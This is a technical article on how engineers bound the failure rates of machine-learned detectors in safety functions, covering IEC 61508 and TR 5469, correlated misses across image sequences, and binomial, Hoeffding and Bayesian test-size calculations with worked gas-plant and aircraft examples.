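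The method is also strict when applied to the leak detector's budget of 0.0046. Staged leaks give one bound instead of two, so an equal split assigns 0.0023 to α and 0.0023 to the probability that the bound is wrong. The engineers would need about 2,640 staged leaks without a miss, or about 1,850 with the most favourable split. An ordinary 95% bound needs about 650, but it doesn't count the remaining doubt against the budget, as Braband and Schäbe's method does. Read as a probability, that doubt is 0.05, more than ten times the budget.

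Braband and Schäbe's explanation of why a model belongs in this budget is less convincing. They hold that ordinary software has only systematic errors, whereas AI software behaves randomly. But a trained model is as deterministic as any other program. Apart from the inputs, only the training sample is random in their example, since another sample would have given other estimates of m and σ, and that randomness ends when training does. The term 2γ then measures how likely the engineers are to be mistaken, and it does not average out over many sites as valve failures do. They partly concede this when they note that γ needs a Bayesian interpretation with a suitable prior. The arithmetic is still usable, provided nobody reads the result as a frequency.

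They do not present the method as ready for use. Even this one-dimensional example led to complicated mathematics, and they pose a slightly harder one as a research challenge: points in a plane, in two classes, with an unknown model. They conclude that if nobody can give a safety argument for that case under assumptions that engineers can check in practice, at least some kinds of AI should not be used in safety functions. Until then, they see two options. Either the AI system's errors must have no critical consequences, or a simpler conventional system with the required SIL must check its decisions and block the dangerous ones. The second option works well for a robot arm about to move, but less well for a leak detector, whose dangerous error is to do nothing. The checking system would have to find the leaks itself, which would make the learned detector largely redundant.

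### Where the standards stood in late 2026

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still in force. It marks the software technique "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Lundteigen reads the edition as excluding AI from safety functions. Braband and Schäbe read the entry more narrowly, as a warning against AI that corrects faults in a running control system, and think it does not cover AI that performs the safety function itself. The narrower reading fits the standard's description of the technique, but an assessor could reasonably take either view.

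TR 5469, from 2024, is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It accepts statistical evidence fairly readily, treating probabilistic testing, which the 2010 edition already lists as a technique, as applicable to AI components if the developers define a target probability and specify the test set systematically. It also states that testing can give only a confidence interval for the error rate under a given input distribution, not a hard upper limit, and that the test data must resemble the data in use. It cites Braband and Schäbe's analysis and repeats two of their three steps, omitting the one that takes a share of the hardware budget.

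TR 5469 suggests including rare but serious events in the data in proportion to their risk instead of their actual frequency. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the raw error rate on such data is not an estimate of p. If half the test leaks at the valley plant were against snow, the raw error rate would be at least 50%, while the true p is 0.004. To recover p, the engineers would have to weight the results for each background by its real share of leaks.

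TR 5469 also introduced the three technology classes that the third edition of IEC 61508 takes over. They depend on what people know how to verify and not on the type of algorithm. A simple linear model whose parameters an engineer set by hand can be class I, while a deep network is more likely to be class II or III. One component may also contain several classes, for example a network in class II that runs on class I software libraries. The 2025 drafts of the third edition treat the classes differently:

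| Class | Meaning in TR 5469 | Draft Part 1 (general requirements) | Draft Part 3 (software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Existing safety standards are sufficient | applies | applies |
| II | Existing standards cover part, and known additional methods can cover the rest | applies together with ISO/IEC TS 22440 | appears to apply |
| III | No known methods achieve the necessary properties | mentions only the hardware that runs the software | appears to apply |

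The entry for Part 3 is uncertain because IEC's draft sentence is garbled, possibly by an edit. It states that the part applies to class I, then lists classes II and III after a semicolon without a verb. Users have to apply Part 3 together with Part 1, so Part 1's narrower scope would probably prevail, which would leave class III software outside the standard.

The final wording may settle this, but it had not yet been published. Voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC's entry for Part 3 still described the new edition as in development. The entry's list of technical changes does not mention the technology classes. For Part 1, IEC lists a clarification of the scope on artificial intelligence, with references to external guidance.

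For class II, that guidance is mainly TS 22440, which was not complete either. Its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, is a committee draft with examples of application, and its comment period closed in April 2026. A developer of a class II detector therefore knows that more requirements are coming but cannot yet rely on a full published set.

A learned detector is not illegal merely because no standards cover it. According to the IET, UK regulators require owners to demonstrate that a system is safe where necessary. Owners of established technology normally do this by following standards and codes of practice, and where there are none, they can argue from first principles. The IET recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe and there is real uncertainty. For a class III detector, a measured failure probability would have to be a large part of any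 argument from first principles because, according to TR 5469, no known development method could take its place.

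## From errors per image to failures per demand

Developers usually test a vision model on a labelled set of single images and report the share it gets wrong. The gas plant's limit of 0.0046 applies to whole leaks, and the camera takes many images of each one. A model that misses the leak in a tenth of images might still catch nearly every leak if its misses are scattered and the system's decision is based on several images. If the misses all fall on the same leaks, the model misses one leak in ten.

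*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the conversion for an aircraft emergency braking system. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and a neural network detects the No Entry signs that mark restricted parts of an airport. When the system confirms a sign, it warns the crew. It can also brake, but Pai analyses only the warning. The pilots are the main safeguard, since they should see the sign themselves and slow down. The warning is a backup in case they are distracted.

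### The limit for one sign

Aviation guidance allows a failure to be more frequent if its effects are mild. A malfunction of this warning counts as "minor", which permits an average of 0.001 per flight hour. This malfunction is the top event of Pai's fault tree and covers both missing and needless warnings. The events below it are malfunctions of the cockpit warning display and of the braking controller, and random hardware failures. The controller malfunctions if the learned component gives it wrong information about a sign.

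Pai follows aviation practice in leaving errors in conventional software out of the tree, but includes the learned component because its inputs are random.

The tree also corrects an earlier one in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). According to Pai, that paper treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning system. But a warning can be missing when all the equipment works, because the network did not recognise the sign.

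An average flight lasts four hours, so 0.001 per flight hour comes to 0.004 per flight. The budget for missed signs is a tenth of that, 0.0004 per flight. An aircraft passes two No Entry signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the figure to 0.0002 per taxi operation. This is in effect a limit per sign, so the detector may miss at most one sign in 5,000.

Limits of this kind are becoming common in aviation research. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) sets a limit of 0.0001 per approach for failing to detect a runway, which it classes as a "major" failure.

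### Twelve images and six hits

The system collects the network's answers for 12 images and confirms a sign if at least six are hits, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more images.

The number 12 depends on how fast the aircraft moves and how soon it can stop. Pai assumes a taxiing speed of up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), a pilot reaction time of three seconds, braking at up to 6 m/s², and detection from no more than 85 metres. The aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to collect the images.

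Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the 12 results are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of missing the sign is

P(7 or more misses) = Σ (12 choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12.

If the network is wrong on one image in ten (p = 0.1), the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.000047, where 792 is the number of ways to choose seven images out of 12. Eight or more misses add about 0.000003. The total is 0.00005, a quarter of the limit, so the network would miss one sign in 20,000.

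The result rises steeply with p. It reaches the limit of 0.0002 at p = 0.124, and at p = 0.2 it is 0.0039, nearly 80 times the value at p = 0.1. Pai therefore sets 0.1 as the requirement and treats 0.124 as the maximum acceptable value.

The permitted miss rate also depends on the threshold. It would be about 0.17 if five hits were enough and about 0.08 if the system needed seven. Dmitriev and colleagues chose five hits and arrived at 0.19 using the Poisson distribution, which approximates counts of rare events and sets no upper limit on the number of misses. Pai finds their justification weak and notes that they acknowledged the binomial to be more precise. By the binomial formula, a miss rate of 0.19 with a threshold of five hits gives 0.0004 missed signs per encounter, which is twice Pai's limit but equal to the budget per flight before the halving.

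### Images of the same sign

Much more depends on whether the misses are independent, and there is little reason to think they are. The camera takes all 12 images within about a second, so a low sun behind the sign, dirt on the sign, or a drop of water on part of the lens will affect all of them. The network has no memory, so one miss does not cause the next, but it is deterministic and will tend to give very similar images the same answer.

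In the extreme case, each sign is either recognisable in all 12 images or in none. With p = 0.1, the system misses a tenth of all signs, 500 times the limit, and voting does not help.

A less extreme case is more realistic. Suppose that on 5% of approaches the light is bad and the network misses half the images, independently of one another. On the other 95% it misses 7.9%. The overall miss rate is still 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.079 = 0.1, so the test set would give the same result as before. In bad light, the probability of seven or more misses is 0.387. In good light it is about 0.00001. The system therefore misses

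0.05 × 0.387 + 0.95 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.019

of all signs, or nearly 100 times the limit. Almost all of these failures happen in bad light.

Even if bad light were much rarer, affecting one approach in 2,000, it would contribute 0.0005 × 0.387 ≈ 0.00019, nearly the whole budget of 0.0002. But it would raise the miss rate per image by only about 0.0002, too little to notice in a figure of 0.1.

This kind of clustering appears in driving data. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) ran a lidar (laser scanner) detector on 25,200 recorded frames, about 1.4 hours of driving. They found 17 frames with a miss that could have led to a severe collision, all from three events. If the misses had been independent, the chance of any two occurring in consecutive frames would have been about 1%. Three events are a small sample, but they are hard to reconcile with independence.

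Long gaps in detection also do more harm than short, scattered ones. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations of a car following another vehicle. Detecting the lead vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection frequency of about 75%. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect, and a car that detected the lead vehicle infrequently could still avoid a collision if every gap was short.

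Independence is nevertheless a common assumption. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) adopts it in its fault tree and cites other work that does the same. The assumption simplifies the arithmetic, but in the braking example it can change the failure probability by a factor of up to 2,000, the ratio of 0.1 to 0.00005.

### Whether the requirements meet the target by construction

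Pai accepts that the images are correlated, which violates the binomial model's independence assumption, but argues that the model serves only to set requirements. Engineers must then verify the system on realistically correlated data, without using the binomial model. This is reasonable, because developers need a target before they have a detector to test.

Pai goes further and argues that the requirements meet the target "by construction". A detector's behaviour can range from getting every sequence right to getting every sequence wrong, with random behaviour in between. Pai derived the requirements from the target by assuming random behaviour so, on this argument, any real detector that satisfies them should also meet the target.

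The premise is true, but it does not support the conclusion. Every possible detector lies between the best and the worst case, including the one that misses a tenth of all signs. The conclusion requires that a real detector with a miss rate of 0.1 fail no more often than a random one with the same miss rate. The examples above show that it can fail hundreds of times more often.

Even if misses are not independent, the share of signs missed cannot exceed 12p/7, because every missed sign involves at least seven missed images and the average approach has 12p missed images. For p = 0.1 this bound is 0.17, which is even worse than the case where the 12 images are always either all missed or all detected. The share would reach the bound if the misses always came in groups of exactly seven. To guarantee the limit of 0.0002 from the miss rate alone, p would have to be at most 0.00012, more than 800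 times stricter than Pai's 0.1.

A low miss rate per image is not necessary either. A network that always missed the sign in the six most distant images and always recognised it in the six nearest would have a miss rate of 0.5 per image but would still recognise every sign.

The first of Pai's ten requirements is the target itself, a limit of 0.0002 per taxi operation. A detector that engineers have verified against all ten meets the target, but only because of the first. The limit of 0.1 per image is a sensible design goal, and a detector that falls well short of it probably needs more work, but meeting that limit cannot replace a test on whole approaches.

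In such a test, each approach counts as one trial, so 12,000 images from 1,000 approaches give 1,000 trials. The same caution about counting images from one approach separately applies to the 26,393 independent samples that Pai calculates for checking the miss rate per image.

Engineers can also check recorded approaches for correlated misses. If misses were independent with p = 0.1, about four approaches in 1,000 would have five or more misses. In the example with bad light on 5% of approaches, about 42 in 1,000 would, so 1,000 recordings would easily be enough to reveal the correlation. They would probably not reveal a condition that affects one approach in 2,000, because more often than not they would include no approach with that condition.

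### Errors that matter and errors that do not

Pai counts every failure to recognise the sign as a miss, which is reasonable when there is one sign and the aircraft is heading for it. A car's detector makes many errors that could not hurt anyone, such as overlooking a parked car far down a side street. Including those in the error rate would make the detector look worse than it is and might hide a few errors that are dangerous.

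Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, separate hazardous misperceptions from benign ones by working backwards from a crash. In their example, a car with a lidar detector running at ten frames a second approaches a stopped car in a city at up to 40 km/h. A tracker keeps the stopped car on record until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Using physics and simulation, they found that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or another five missed frames, causes a crash if it happens at the worst moment. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses in an approach of at most 55 frames. They count only misses of the car directly ahead. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the scenario and counts a miss as hazardous only if the car is inside a marked region of the image.

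Salay and colleagues then apply the binomial formula with 14 and 55 in place of seven and 12. Because they expected more misses in crowded scenes, they calculate these separately:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share of frames with a miss | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on that share (99% confidence) | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Resulting bound on 14 or more misses | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
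| Largest share of all scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the total | 0.000011 | 0.000089 |

The total is about 0.0001 per encounter with a stopped car, and crowded scenes contribute 89% of it. Yet the detector missed a slightly smaller share of crowded frames than of other frames. The bound for crowded scenes is high only because the sample had just 67 crowded frames, with three misses among them, and the binomial formula greatly magnifies the resulting uncertainty. This is a good reason to collect more crowded scenes, but it is not evidence that the detector handles them badly.

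Splitting the scenes removes some of the correlation, because frames from a crowded approach are no longer averaged with frames from an empty road. Some correlation remains, however. Salay and colleagues note that a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably miss it in every later frame, so the binomial formula does not hold for such cars.

### Why false alarms need their own limit

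A false alarm leaves the gas plant safe, but a car that brakes hard for a nonexistent obstacle may be hit from behind. Oboril and colleagues therefore distinguish errors that make a situation look more dangerous than it is, such as false alarms, from errors that make it look less dangerous, such as misses. An error in distance or speed can be of either kind, depending on its direction. Errors of both kinds are safety-relevant only if they change what the car does, by causing needless emergency braking or preventing necessary braking.

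A miss is dangerous when there is something ahead to hit, and a false alarm is dangerous when another vehicle follows closely. Oboril and colleagues calculate that a false alarm on a motorway can cause a severe collision only if it lasts at least a second and the vehicle behind is within 20 metres at 130 km/h. They therefore leave false alarms out of their motorway example, which seems acceptable there but might not be in dense city traffic.

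Separate limits are also necessary because developers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. In the aircraft, lowering the threshold from six hits to five would raise the tolerable miss rate from 0.124 to about 0.17. But suppose the network also reports a sign in 5% of images without one, independently in each image. The probability that 12 such images produce a false confirmation is 0.000011 with a threshold of six and 0.00018 with a threshold of five. Fifteen minutes of taxiing contain about 750 periods of 1.2 seconds, so the crew would get a false warning on about one taxi trip in 120 with the higher threshold and one in seven with the lower. Crews who get false warnings that often might soon learn to ignore all the warnings, including correct ones.

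Pai derives limits only for misses and leaves false alarms to later work, conceding that the present requirements are too optimistic without them.

### From failures per demand to failures per hour

As at the gas plant, engineers multiply the failure probability per demand by the demand rate, here counted per hour. Two signs in a four-hour flight make 0.5 demands per flight hour. The limit of 0.0002 per sign then corresponds to 0.0001 per flight hour, a tenth of what the whole warning function may use. With a miss rate of 0.1 per image, the results are:

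| How the misses are related | Missed signs per sign encountered | Missed signs per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in all 12 images | 0.00005 | 0.000025 |
| Bad light on 5% of approaches | 0.019 | 0.0097 |
| All 12 images missed or none | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Limit | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

In the last case before the limit, missed signs alone would exceed the 0.001 allowed for the top event by a factor of 50. These averages stay the same even if one spell of bad weather causes several misses in a row, but such runs affect how much a test record can prove.

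The figure per flight hour also depends on flight length. On one-hour flights the aircraft would still pass two signs per flight, so the same detector, if it exactly met 0.0002 per sign, would miss 0.0004 signs per flight hour, four times its share.

A very small time unit can make a failure rate look reassuring. Salay and colleagues assume that the car meets a stopped car at every junction, with a junction every 500 metres, and that 14 misses always cause a crash. They calculate a crash rate of 0.00000022 per frame. At ten frames a second, that is about 0.008 per hour, or one crash in 125 hours of driving. Even SIL 1 requires a rate below 0.00001 per hour. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic and the calculation is meant to illustrate their method, but the result is still far from supporting a usable safety claim for this detector.

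Much driving does not divide neatly into demands, because a car may follow another for an hour. For such continuous driving, Oboril and colleagues multiply the hourly rate of severe misses by the share of time in which a miss would cause a collision. They estimate this share at about 20% from drone recordings of German motorways. Human drivers there have a severe accident about once in 130,000 hours. For a car to average a million hours between severe accidents, its perception system could make at most five severe misses in that time. This calculation underestimates the collision rate if misses are more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere, as they may be when, for example, heavy spray both hides the car ahead and makes it brake.

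The estimated collision rate also depends on what counts as one error. Oboril and colleagues counted missed frames. Their recording had 17, or about 12 an hour, which implies a severe collision roughly every 0.4 hours. Counting the three events instead gives about two errors an hour and a collision every 2.3 hours. They acknowledge that counting frames treats one miss lasting 500 frames the same as 100 misses lasting five frames each. They used a research detector and assumed that every car ahead was standing still, so neither collision estimate describes a commercial vehicle.

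## How many tests a claimed failure rate needs

The gas plant's detector may miss at most 0.46% of leaks. The equation behind the bound of 0.058 for 50 staged leaks without a miss, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, also shows how many leaks this budget requires. To rule out a failure probability of p or more at 95% confidence, the detector must find every one of n leaks, drawn independently from the operational profile, where

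n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and n is about 4.6/p.

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests, 95% confidence | Failure-free tests, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.0046 (leak detector) | 650 | 999 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

A target ten times stricter needs ten times as many tests. If a crew can stage five leaks a day, 650 leaks take 130 days, while the 29,956 needed for a PFD of 0.0001 take more than 16 years.

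A detector must be much better than its target to be likely to pass such a test. One that misses exactly 0.46% of leaks has only a 5% chance of passing, as intended, but even one that misses 0.1%, less than a quarter of the allowed rate, passes only about half the time. To have a 90% chance of finding all 650 leaks, a detector can miss no more than about one leak in 6,200.

### When the detector misses some leaks

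With k failures in n tests, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

Σ (n choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i = 0 to k.

This is the exact binomial (or Clopper–Pearson) bound. With one miss in 1,000 leaks, the bound is 0.0047, which is just over the detector's budget, although the observed miss rate is 0.001.

Engineers can also use the formula to plan a test that tolerates a few misses. For the budget of 0.0046 it gives:

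| Misses allowed | Leaks needed | Miss rate at which a detector has a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 650 | 0.00016 |
| 1 | 1,030 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 1,684 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 3,684 | 0.0019 |

All four plans have a 5% chance of accepting a detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit, but the larger plans are more likely to accept a good detector. A detector with a miss rate of 0.0019 would pass the largest test nine times in ten and the smallest about three times in ten.

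For a function that works continuously, hours of operation replace the number of demands. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in t hours is e^(−λt), so ruling out a rate of λ or more at 95% confidence takes 3/λ hours without a failure. With one failure, it takes about 4.7/λ hours. Showing that a function meets the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour therefore takes 3 million failure-free hours, which is 342 years for one machine or about 3.4 years for 100 identical ones.

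### Fixing a failure and testing again

Engineers must decide before the test how many misses to allow. Suppose they plan for 650 leaks without a miss, get one miss, and continue to 1,030 leaks as if they had planned to allow one. A detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

Developers also rarely leave a known fault in place. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) worked out how testing should proceed after a fix. Their example was the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. It had to achieve a PFD of 0.001, a fairly modest target because a simple backup system without software could also shut the reactor down. The licence was based on qualitative arguments, but the utility also offered a statistical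 test of 5,000 simulated demands with no failures allowed. For 99% confidence, 4,603 failure-free demands would have been enough. The utility's engineers defined the operational profile first by type of accident, such as a pipe break, and then by details such as the size and location of the break.

If the system failed on a demand, the regulator would insist on a fix. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. Littlewood and Wright point out that this is less strict than it seems, because it ignores the failure as well as the successes before it, and any system, however poor, will eventually pass if people repeat the test often enough. A leak detector exactly on the limit would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even if retraining did nothing to improve it.

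Their alternative counts every demand since testing began. It starts from a prior that treats all values of the PFD as equally plausible, and requires 4,602 demands in total if none fails, 6,635 if one fails and 8,402 if two fail. If the software fails on demand 1,000, the repaired version must therefore complete another 5,635 demands without failing. If it fails on demand 4,000, the repaired version needs only 2,635 more, which is fewer than the original test required.

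Littlewood and Wright disliked that last result and preferred to state the target as a prediction, for example a 99% probability of no failure in the next 46 demands. Meeting this target also takes 4,602 demands with no failures, but 9,229 with one, so a failure always leads to a longer test than the original.

Both versions assume the fix leaves the PFD unchanged. Giving no credit for the repair is sensible, since the fault may have caused only a tiny share of failures. But a repair can also make software worse, and Littlewood and Wright concede that their rules do not allow for this. This omission is serious for a trained model, because retraining can change its answer to any image. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* treats changed software as a new item, in which case the old detector's successes would not be evidence about the new one.

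The engineers can avoid this problem more simply by fixing the number of attempts in advance and dividing the 5% among them. With two attempts at 2.5% each, the detector must find all of about 800 leaks to pass on either attempt. With ten attempts at 0.5% each, it must find all of about 1,150. The chance that any inadequate version passes then stays below 5%, however retraining changed the detector.

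Recorded leaks are much cheaper than staged ones, so developers will want to test each new version on the same recordings. Reusing the recordings is safe under the divided rule if developers learn only whether the previous version passed. If they see which leaks it missed and train on those, the next version will probably find them even if it is no better at finding others, so the recordings will no longer measure performance on new leaks.

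### The cost of a more general bound

Pai's figure of 26,393 images for checking the aircraft network's miss rate comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true average. It requires

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the tolerance and δ is the probability of a larger deviation. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between the required miss rate of 0.1 and the maximum of 0.124, and δ to 0.001. The usual normal approximation, n = z²p(1 − p)/ε² with z = 3.29, gives only about 6,800 images at a miss rate of 0.1. Pai acknowledges that such alternatives could need fewer samples if their assumptions hold.

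Hoeffding's inequality requires many tests because it holds for any distribution of values between 0 and 1, so it must allow for the largest possible variance. That variance is 0.25, which occurs at a miss rate of 0.5. At a miss rate of 0.1, the variance is only 0.09.

The difference is far greater when failures are rare. For the leak detector, a one-sided Hoeffding bound at 95% confidence needs ln 20 / (2 × 0.0046²), or about 70,800 leaks without a miss, which is 109 times the 650 above. The ratio is about 1/(2p), so it grows as the target becomes stricter. The normal approximation is too lenient, because after a test without misses the estimated variance is zero, and so is the upper bound. For pass/fail results, the exact binomial bound is valid at any sample size, and there is little reason to use either of the others.

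Hoeffding's inequality nevertheless has a central place in a recent proposal for certifying AI systems. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, observe that laws such as the EU AI Act demand acceptable risk without giving a number. In their scheme, an authority first fixes an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then tests the model from outside:

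- A program draws random images and adds many random disturbances to each.
- For each disturbed image it records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer.
- It fits a normal distribution to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and reads the probability of a misclassification from the tail.
- It averages the results over all images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

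The system passes if the resulting upper bound is no higher than the authority's limit. Publishing that limit before anyone runs the test is good practice because it stops developers from choosing a limit to suit the result.

The statistics are harder to defend at the failure rate Levy and Perl choose. Their example is an automatic braking system for cars, with aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹, and they note that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the sample size in advance. At 99% confidence, the sample size is ln 100 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. A laboratory that processed a million images a second would need 73,000 years for this test, compared with 77 minutes for the 4.6 billion images of an ordinary failure-free test, though that many independent images may not be available. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and could lead developers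 to abandon models that are safe enough.

The normal distribution is also a weak point, because a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the mean, where a sample of practical size has no data. In a test on text with typing errors, the method came within 0.17 percentage points of the true value. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times the proposed limit. The limit is also per hour of operation, whereas the bound is per disturbed image, and a camera takes thousands of images an hour.

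More fundamentally, the scheme measures disturbances only around images that the model already classifies correctly, so a detector that missed 1% of pedestrians in undisturbed images could in principle still receive a certificate.

### Conditions that the numbers depend on

IEC 61508 has its own version of the failure-free rule, in Annex D of Part 7, for software with a record of earlier use. In the 2000 edition, IEC lists these conditions for a function that acts on demand:

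- The test demands follow the same distribution as demands in operation.
- The tests are independent of one another as regards the causes of failure.
- An adequate mechanism detects any failure.
- There are more than 100 tests, and none fails.

Engineers may pool operating experience from several sites if the sites all run the identical version of the software, have similar operational profiles and report failures effectively.

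The annex's table is stricter than the SIL limits require. For SIL 2 it gives 3,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence, which would establish a PFD of 0.001, the lowest in the band. About 300 are enough for the SIL 2 limit of 0.01. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives this lower figure in its table.

Their main complaint is that people use such tables carelessly. Assessors told Ladkin that many developers want to enter their operating hours and read off a SIL. In a typical case, a client claims SIL 3 for an operating system on the basis of 100 million failure-free hours. An operating system's behaviour depends on earlier inputs, so a single trial would have to include everything between start-up and shutdown, and such a sequence is unlikely ever to occur twice. In a shorter paper, *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating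 Critical Software* (2015), Ladkin finds that establishing an operating system's reliability this way is close to infeasible, although the annex names operating systems as especially suitable for the method.

A trained detector is an easier case because it has no memory of earlier images. If the system combines several images before it decides, Ladkin and Littlewood would count the whole sequence as one input, provided the system returns to the same initial state before the next leak.

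**Representative demands.** Annex D allows engineers to combine sites with "similar" profiles, but Ladkin and Littlewood insist that past and future profiles must be identical. They give the example of software that stops performing its safety function when a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old application but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will occasionally fail, although the profiles differ at only one point. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a product did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it stopped working properly soon after they switched on a jammer.

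No engineer can show that two profiles are identical, but the claim can still hold if the difference is small enough. If 0.5% of future leaks are of a kind absent from the test, and the detector misses all of them, they add 0.005 to its failure probability, which is more than its entire budget of 0.0046. The test can therefore support that budget only if the engineers have good reason to think that untested kinds of leak make up considerably less than 0.5% of future leaks.

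**Independent demands.** Suppose the crew stages the 650 leaks on 13 days, 50 a day, and the weather largely determines whether the detector works. In the extreme case, each day counts as a single trial, and 13 days without a failure show only that the PFD is below 0.21. Spreading the leaks over a year would cost more but give much stronger evidence. If the crew runs all the night-time leaks first for convenience, it also has to finish the programme even after a miss, because the rules for stopping at a failure assume a random order.

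Ladkin and Littlewood require that people detect and record every failure, including any that another fault hides. This is fairly easy with staged leaks because the crew knows when gas is escaping. Records from normal operation are less reliable because a small leak that the detector misses may disperse before anyone finds it. If staff learn of only 80% of missed leaks, 650 leaks without a reported miss support an upper bound of about 0.0058 on the probability of missing a leak, instead of 0.0046.

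A test on recorded images needs correct labels, but the people who label the images tend to overlook the same faint plumes as the model. Suppose a set contains 655 leaks, and the labellers overlook five that the model also misses. The record then shows 650 leaks and no misses, although the true miss rate in the set is 0.0076. If labellers mistake steam for gas, the model is wrongly charged with a miss when it ignores the steam, so this mistake errs on the safe side. Developers can remove this safety margin if they recheck only the images on which the model and the labels disagree, because they will then correct the labels that raise the measured miss rate and leave those that lower it.

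The third edition of the standard may give better guidance. IEC lists a revised Annex D, with new wording, explanations and examples, among the main changes to Part 7.

### Rates too low to test

Even when all the conditions hold, testing cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. IEC 61508 is not entirely consistent about this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

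The classic statement of the limit is Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later recalled that they wrote it in response to a requirement for some safety-critical systems to fail with a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. The 1993 paper finds that none of the available methods can usually demonstrate such a figure. These methods are extrapolating from the decline in failures as developers fix faults, testing a finished version, calculating from the reliability of the parts, and arguing from good engineering practice.

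A formula in Littlewood and Wright's paper makes the difficulty clear. If a system has run for t hours without a failure, and all failure rates seemed equally plausible beforehand, the probability that it will run for another t₀ hours without one is

t / (t + t₀).

A year without failure therefore gives only an even chance of a second such year. A test record supports confident predictions only about periods much shorter than itself. This limit does not prevent a confident prediction for the gas plant, where only three leaks are expected in thirty years. A detector that has found 650 staged leaks will find all of the next three with probability 651/654, or about 99.5%, by the matching formula for demands.

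Redundancy does not remove the limit for software. Two versions that each have a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ would together reach 10⁻¹⁰ only if they failed independently, and testing their independence directly would take as long as testing the pair for the 10⁻¹⁰ rate.

Road vehicles are an intermediate case. In a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the required distance is 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles. One death along the way would raise it to about 435 million.

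Ten thousand cars driving 100 miles a day could cover such distances in about nine months. Keeping the software unchanged for that long is harder. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, note that the RAND calculation assumes a constant failure rate, while manufacturers keep updating their cars and moving them to new places. Zhao and colleagues also expect the eventual target to be far stricter than human performance, perhaps 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. The same fleet would need about 82 years without a death to demonstrate that.

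The RAND calculation also leaves out anything known about a car before its road tests, such as how well engineers have verified a simple backup system that can stop it. Zhao and colleagues argue that such evidence can reduce the testing needed for some targets, though others will remain too strict to verify in practice.

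## Combining earlier evidence with failure-free operation

The gas plant's engineers must stage 650 leaks without a miss even if they already know a good deal about the detector, because a confidence bound is based only on the test results. Bayesian inference lets them use earlier evidence too. An assessor expresses that evidence as a prior, which is a probability distribution for the PFD, and updates it with the test results to obtain a new distribution, the posterior.

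### Updating a beta prior

Assessors often choose a beta distribution as the prior because the arithmetic is easy. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), where α and β set its shape. If the detector then misses k of n leaks, the posterior is also a beta distribution, with parameters α + k and β + n − k. The mean moves from α/(α + β) to (α + k)/(α + β + n), so the prior has the same weight as α + β earlier tests with α failures.

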